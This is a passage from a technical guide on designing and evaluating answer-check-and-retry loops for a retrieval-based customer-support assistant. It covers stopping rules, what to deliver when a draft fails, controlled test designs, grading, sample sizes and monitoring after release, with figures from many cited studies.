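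The fall in accuracy may be larger than it would be in a system that answers from documents. These models had no passages to check their answers against, and the feedback prompt asked for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, which may have encouraged needless changes. Still, the results are a good reason to use a separate checker and limit the number of rounds.

### When to stop

One retry is a sensible default. Published systems allow one to three (*RH-RAG* allows three), but another attempt is worthwhile only if something relevant has changed. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) notes that a model at temperature zero gives the same reply to an unchanged request, and recommends limiting the number of attempts and stopping as soon as a reply repeats.

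The shop's software should stop if the second draft still contains the claim it was meant to correct or remove. A third draft makes sense if a new search has found a relevant passage or if a different model will write it. The software should also stop when another attempt would exceed the time limit. Each answer and check takes 4.5 seconds, so a third draft would bring the total wait to 13.5 seconds.

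### When the last draft fails

The system then needs a fixed rule for what the customer receives when the loop ends. The table shows five options for the blender question if free postage is still in the last draft.

| Exit | What the customer gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "Our help pages don't say. Please contact us." | Loses three supported claims |
| Show the passages | The two help-page passages, word for word | The customer has to work out the answer |
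| Add a warning | The whole draft, with a note that the shop can't confirm free postage | The customer may rely on the claim anyway |
| Remove the failed claim | The 30 days, the receipt and the account page | Could remove a correct claim or an important condition |
| Pass to a person | A reply from staff | Slow and expensive |

Removing the failed claim is the best option here, because the rest still answers the question. It would be a bad choice if the check had wrongly flagged the receipt requirement, since the customer would then see a 30-day promise without its condition. The software can reduce this risk by treating a promise and its conditions as one claim and keeping or removing them together.

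If the failed claim is the whole answer, as it would be for a customer asking about postage, removing it leaves nothing to deliver. Showing the source passages is then usually more helpful than a bare refusal, provided they are relevant. Vekariya's system does this after one failed retry, accepting less polished answers in exchange for what the article calls "zero hallucination risk". This avoids text the model might have invented, but the passages can still be wrong. The article opens with an assistant that gave a wrong answer from an outdated tax table, and showing the passage would have shown the same outdated table.

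A refusal can also explain the problem. After a set number of failed attempts, Wei and colleagues' system declines to confirm the user's claim and reports how it contradicts the video. The shop could do the same when two help pages give different return periods, and alert staff to fix them. Teams should track how often a refusal was avoidable. In a study by do Rosario and colleagues, 11% of CustomGPT.ai's refusals came with citations, which the researchers count as declining despite usable evidence. A citation doesn't prove that the passage contained the answer, so someone has to read a sample of these refusals.

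Warnings work best when they name the doubtful claim, and the software has to add them in the right cases. Vekariya combines four signals into a confidence score: 30% for the relevance of the passages, 25% for citations, 25% for consistency with the sources and 20% for how recently someone verified the documents. The system delivers answers that score at least 0.85 and adds a disclaimer to those between 0.60 and 0.85. If the score is below 0.60, it shows the documents. As with averaged claim scores, a single failure barely lowers the total. An answer with one contradicted claim and perfect marks elsewhere scores 0.925, so it goes out without a disclaimer. A contradicted claim should trigger an exit directly.

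Passing the question to a person makes sense when a mistake would be serious or when the passages conflict. The team should estimate the workload first. If the check flags 30% of first drafts and a third of the second drafts also fail, staff will receive one question in ten. *Hybrid AI Patterns* also suggests passing the question to a stronger model. This is cheaper than using a person, and the stronger model may not repeat the first model's error, but its answer needs checking too.

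### Checking the evidence first

Checking the evidence before the model writes the answer can also reduce retries. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step system built at Bloomberg for employees' questions about internal documents.

1. A language model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents.
2. Ordinary software compares each passage with the document it came from, using overlapping runs of five words. It keeps passages with more than 70% overlap and trims those with less. If there is no overlap, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents, and deletes it if it finds no match.
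3. A second model call writes the answer from the remaining passages only.

The two calls took about 12 seconds per question, compared with about 10 for a baseline that wrote its answer in one call. The second call adds little time because its prompt is much shorter than the first call's.

A loop built on the same baseline, with a 0.5-second check, would average 10.5 × (1 + p) seconds, where p is the share of answers flagged. It would be faster than EvidenT on average if it flagged fewer than 14% of answers. If it flagged 30%, it would average 13.65 seconds, and customers whose answers were flagged would wait 21 seconds. EvidenT adds about two seconds to every question, which is easier to plan for and makes the longest waits much shorter.

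On about 500 real questions, Kabra and colleagues counted how often an answer cited at least one document that experts had marked as sufficient. The share rose from 52% with ordinary prompting to 77% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 73% to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B. The share of answers that cited pages the search hadn't returned fell to zero, from 31% for the 8B model and 18% for the 70B model. The citations improved, but these figures don't measure whether every claim had support.

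The final answer does not go through a separate support check, but about 98% of its ten-word sequences appeared in the cited documents, which leaves the model little room to invent anything. The model can still mislead by joining two accurate quotations, for instance if it attaches the receipt rule for opened appliances to a different product.

Kabra and colleagues intend the system for answers that stay close to the source, not for ones that require much paraphrasing or synthesis. It suits questions about the shop's returns policy, because a few copied sentences answer most of them. To compare two blenders using dozens of reviews, the model has to write text that no passage contains word for word, so a check on the finished answer is more useful.

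## Testing whether the loop is worth having

If a system makes fewer unsupported claims after a team adds a loop, the improvement could come from the check, the second attempt or the stricter wording. A before-and-after comparison can't show which, because the team added all three at once. If the wording accounts for most of the improvement, the team can move it to the first prompt and drop the check and the second attempt.

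### Five versions on the same questions

The test runs five versions of the system on the same questions, with the same retrieved passages.

| Version | Answers the model writes again | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| No check | None | None |
| Strict prompt for all | None | None (the stricter rules are in the first prompt) |
| Random retry | A random share, equal to the flagged share | Stricter rules, without naming any failed claims |
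| Plain retry | Flagged answers | The original prompt, unchanged |
| Full loop | Flagged answers | Stricter rules and the failed claims |

The full loop's improvement over random retry measures what the check contributes, and its improvement over plain retry measures what the stricter request contributes. Any benefit from naming the failed claims is included in both differences, because naming them requires the check and changes the request. Plain retry's improvement over no check measures the value of a second attempt at flagged answers. If the full loop does no better than using the strict prompt for every answer, the team has little reason to build it.

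The test doesn't need a version that regenerates randomly chosen answers with the original prompt, because a new draft from the same prompt is on average as good as the first. Retrying failed answers with the original prompt can still help, since drafts that fail the check probably turned out worse than usual. These retries need a temperature above zero, or the model will mostly produce the same answer again.

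Every version except the strict prompt can share one set of first drafts. For random retry, the team can regenerate every answer once and calculate the score from the two sets of drafts. If 30% of answers are flagged, the random-retry score is 70% of the first drafts' average score plus 30% of the second drafts' average score. The team should grade second drafts before any final check or fallback, then separately grade what the full loop would deliver.

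All five versions should run at about the same time. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a test case that gave the same verdicts in nine of ten runs at temperature zero, then the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

Mohammadi's main experiment shows why the strict prompt should also be tested without the loop. The questions had three parts, only some of which were covered by the supplied material. One added sentence told the model to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part. The share of uncovered parts with an unsupported claim fell from 71% to 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama also left out 7% of the parts it could have answered. This was a pilot with 30 cases, but the effect is very large. If a loop had been added to a prompt without that sentence, it could have been credited with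 an improvement that the sentence produces by itself.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found that many studies had overrated self-correction by starting from weak prompts or using information about the right answer. For example, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) re-examined a task in which a model had to write a text that used every concept on a list. When the first prompt asked for all the concepts, the results were better than those from the original study's correction loop. Adding the loop to the better prompt made the results worse.

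A second attempt can also help or hurt without any check. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B revise 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that software could verify. Feedback from a judge that had seen the instructions raised the share of requirements met by 3.8 percentage points. Asking the models to revise without feedback raised it by 2.5 points, so at most about a third of the gain came from the judge. On school arithmetic, the same request lowered Llama's accuracy by 19.3 points.

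### What to record

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Number per answer, and share of answers with at least one |
| Correctness | Whether the answer matches the facts, judged separately from support |
| Completeness | Share of the essential facts that the answer includes |
| Refusals | Counted separately for questions the documents do and don't answer |
| Helpful fixes | Wrong first drafts that regeneration put right |
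| Harmful changes | Right first drafts that regeneration made wrong |
| Delay | Median and 95th percentile |

To measure completeness, the team needs a list of the facts a good answer should contain. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026) made such lists in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* for a system that answers staff questions at an X-ray research facility. They split each reference answer into three to ten small facts, marked the essential ones and counted how many appeared in the system's answer. For the shop's blender question, the essential facts are the 30 days, the receipt and the account page. An answer that leaves out only the receipt scores 2/3, even if everything in it is supported.

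Fixes and harmful changes need separate counts because they can cancel out in the total. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) compared first and revised answers to 1,319 mathematics problems. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct answers to 1,216, after fixing 27 answers and damaging 31. OLMo-3-7B stayed at 533 with no answers fixed or damaged, because its verifier kept the original answers.

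Every question should count in the totals, including those the system declined. Otherwise, a version can look accurate by answering only the easy ones. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared correcting flagged answers with supplying retrieved facts for every question. Supplying facts every time made the model decline more often, and correcting only flagged answers did better once declined questions counted.

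### Grading with something other than the trigger

Testing the loop requires a different measure from the score that triggers regeneration, because every answer the loop delivers has already passed that score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain unsupported claims, and the check catches 86, which the loop regenerates until they pass. The delivered answers still include the 14 the check missed and any regenerated answers that wrongly passed, but the check's score would count none of them as unsupported.

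Retrying also favours answers that the scorer wrongly accepts. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that this can happen whether developers train a model against a score, select outputs by it or rewrite prompts to raise it, and that they need evidence of quality from another source. Kumar and colleagues graded revisions with software for the same reason. If the judge that gives feedback and the judge that grades the result make the same errors, those errors look like improvements.

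In *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG*, Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara (2026) tested a retry loop on 150 questions about company filings, using GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy rose from 53% to 86% when the judge had the reference answers, but a loop with those answers can retry only the wrong drafts and stop at the first right one. Three independent attempts, each with a 53% chance of being right, would reach 90% that way. Without the reference answers, the judge accepted only 31% of the loop's answers. Removing the stricter wording from the retries lowered this to 28%, a difference well within the margin of error. Acceptance by the loop's own judge is also a poor measure of quality.

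The grader should come from a different model family than both the answering model and the checker. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B judged its own additions to a database of facts more leniently than DeepSeek-V3 did. People should also label a sample without knowing which version produced each answer, since automatic judges often disagree. In Mohammadi's test without the added sentence, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 54% of parts properly and Llama 44% with Haiku as the judge, but 30% and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge.

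The grader must also not count refusals as unsupported claims. Mohammadi ran RAGAS, a common automatic faithfulness score, on 20 responses. All 20 scored below 1, including five with no unsupported claims, partly because RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A grader like this would penalise versions that correctly decline to answer.

The sample needs to include answers that passed the check as well as flagged ones, as it did for setting the threshold, because all of the check's misses are among the passed answers. Using the strict prompt for every answer also changes answers that the check would have passed, so a sample of only flagged answers would leave out most of the benefits and damage of doing so.

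### Answering with Faithfulness

Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025), in *Generate but Verify*, propose a way to evaluate the answering model and the check together, which they call Answering with Faithfulness. The system receives a question and passages, and returns an answer and a yes-or-no prediction of whether the passages support it. Precision and recall here describe answers that pass, whereas elsewhere they describe flags:

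precision = supported answers that pass / all answers that pass

recall = supported answers that pass / questions the passages can answer

Suppose the passages can answer 80 of 100 questions. The model gives supported answers to 60, and the check passes 54 of those along with 6 unsupported answers. Precision is 54 of the 60 passed answers, or 90%, and recall is 54 of the 80 answerable questions, or 67.5%. This recall is the share of supported answers that the check passes (54/60) times the share of answerable questions that get a supported answer (60/80), so needless refusals lower it even if the check makes no mistakes.

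The researchers tested six open models on three sets of short factual questions. The table gives the average F1 for four of the models. All four methods had the model reason about the passages before answering.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver every answer | 56.7 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Instruct the model to decline if the passages lack the answer | 54.7 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
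| Ask beforehand whether the passages contain an answer | 56.9 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Check the finished answer by entailment | 59.0 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 72.5 |

Checking the finished answer worked best in every comparison, but for Qwen it beat the instruction to decline by only 0.2 points. The check also had a small advantage because its F1 was measured at the threshold that scored best on the test data. With a large model, using the strict prompt for every question may therefore be hard to beat, although a separate check still lets the developer trade precision against recall.

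Filice and colleagues then replaced the answers that failed. When Falcon 3B answered general-knowledge questions from a basic prompt without the reasoning step, replacing a random fifth of its answers with answers from Llama 70B gave 59.2% accuracy. Choosing the fifth by entailment gave 64.5%. The random replacement is needed to separate the effect of the check from the effect of the better model. Accuracy without any replacement works out at about 56.6%, so roughly a third of the 7.9-point gain came from the better model and the rest from the check.

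In another test, the same model answered again from memory whenever the check failed. The check helped much more where the search often failed. On biomedical questions, half of which had no passage with the answer, accuracy rose by 10.4 points for Llama 70B and 8.1 for Qwen 72B, but hardly at all for the two Falcon models. On the other two sets, where more than 80% of questions had a suitable passage, no model gained more than 1.6 points.

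The researchers also prove that better precision and recall improve the whole system, provided that the fallback succeeds equally often on questions whose answers passed the check and questions whose answers failed it. In the example with 100 questions, a fallback that succeeds 30% of the time adds 12 good answers to the 54 that pass, for a total of 66. Without a check the total is 60, which is also the total with a fallback that succeeds 15% of the time. A second draft from the same model and passages probably doesn't meet the proof's condition, because flagged questions tend to be harder, so the team should measure how often second drafts succeed on flagged questions. The study also covers only answers containing a single fact, whereas a longer answer can be partly supported.

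### A pipeline compared with an unassisted model

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) tests a pipeline on 650 questions. Llama 3.1 8B first answers from memory, and the software delivers that answer if the answer's confidence score is high enough. Otherwise, the software searches trusted sources, then the open web if necessary. It filters the results, has the model write a new answer and checks each claim against the documents. If no answer passes, it returns an apology.

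A second model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the pipeline's answers with those Llama gave from memory.

| Benchmark | Questions | Pipeline preferred | Tie | Unassisted model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | 86 | 72 | 10 | 4 |
| MMLU Global Facts | 50 | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| FreshQA | 150 | 97 | 37 | 16 |
| TruthfulQA | 150 | 82 | 56 | 12 |
| HaluEval | 150 | 75 | 45 | 30 |

The table leaves out 64 TimeQA questions that failed because the search service's quota ran out. On the other 586, the judge preferred the pipeline's answer 62% of the time. This is good evidence that the full pipeline answers better than a small model relying on memory, especially for dates and statistics.

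The comparison with the unassisted model can't show whether the loop helped, because that model had no documents. Ordinary retrieval with a single answer might have won nearly as often. The study has no equivalent of the five-way test's "no check" version, which would use retrieval without the final check. It also reports that documents supported 79% to 86% of claims on four of the benchmarks, but the pipeline's last check selects answers using a similar measure.

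In about 30 of the 65 losses, the model's existing knowledge was enough for a good answer. In about 14, the pipeline accepted a false premise. For instance, it found documents about Lionel Messi's first World Cup win and confirmed that he had won a second. In about 12, the judge preferred a short "No" to a long, hedged denial, which is a difference in style more than in accuracy.

### How many answers to label

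Suppose the shop labels 200 supported answers and finds that the check flagged 54 of them, a false-alarm rate of 27%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 200) = 0.062

or about 6 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 33%, which means between 210 and 330 needless regenerations for every 1,000 supported answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, or about 800.

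When two versions answer the same questions, only the answers that differ in correctness help show which version is better. As a rough rule, the gap between the number of fixes and the number of harmful changes should be more than twice the square root of their sum. If the full loop fixes 15 of 500 answers and damages 5, the gap is 10, above the required 8.9, so the improvement is probably real. With 12 fixes and 8 harmful changes, the gap is only 4 and could easily be chance.

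Small tests often can't show whether the loop helps. Sainju and colleagues used 50 questions, with GPT-5.4 writing the answers. The share of unsupported claims was 9.4% with their hybrid search alone and 7.9% with the corrective loop added, but the test was too small to establish a difference between the two. Even at this size, evaluating five versions took about 5,000 model calls.

### After release

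The team should test the threshold again before it changes the answering model, either prompt, the checker, the way the software splits claims or the search method. It should also retest when the collection gains a new kind of document, such as price tables among ordinary prose, or when there is a lasting change in what customers ask. Adding a few more help pages of the usual kind probably doesn't require a new test.

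A threshold can also work less well when the base rate of hallucination changes, as happened in Cherif's tests. In *Grounding Probes*, a detector's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.763 overall but about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of answers. Part of that drop would occur at any threshold.

Some changes happen without the team's knowledge, so the software should log signals that could reveal them.

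| Signal | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of drafts flagged, by topic | New kinds of questions, more unsupported claims or more false alarms |
| Distribution of raw support scores | An updated checker or a different style of answer |
| Search scores and empty searches | Missing documents, a broken index or new topics |
| Share of second drafts that pass | Passages that lack the answer, or a claim the checker always rejects |
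| Refusals, complaints and transfers to staff | Lost content or errors that the check misses |
| Median and 95th-percentile delay | More retries or a slower service |

When live scores change, a fixed set of questions, passages and saved answers helps to locate the cause. If the checker's scores on the saved answers change, the checker has changed. If those scores stay the same but new answers to the same questions score differently, the answering model or its prompt has changed. If neither set of scores changes, the cause is probably the documents, the search or the traffic.

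The flag rate alone is a weak signal of how many answers are unsupported. With the RAGTruth verifier's error rates, a system with 5% unsupported answers flags 30% of its drafts. If the share of unsupported answers doubles to 10%, the flag rate rises only to 33%. An increase in the false-alarm rate from 27% to 30% would have the same effect. The team can tell these apart by labelling some of the flagged drafts. The share of flags that are right rises from 14% to 26% if unsupported answers have doubled, but falls to 13% if false alarms have increased. About 200 labelled flags would usually be enough to distinguish them. The team should keep labelling some passed answers too, because a new type of error that the check misses won't affect the flag rate.

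A new threshold won't fix every problem these signals reveal. Sainju and colleagues had to deal with changed response formats and preprocessing steps that had silently switched off. Xiong and colleagues found that their number check rejected "$394.3 billion" when the source had "$394,300 million". The team should therefore read a sample of recent flags before recalibrating. It should also log the versions of the model, checker, prompts and document index with every answer so it can trace a sudden change.
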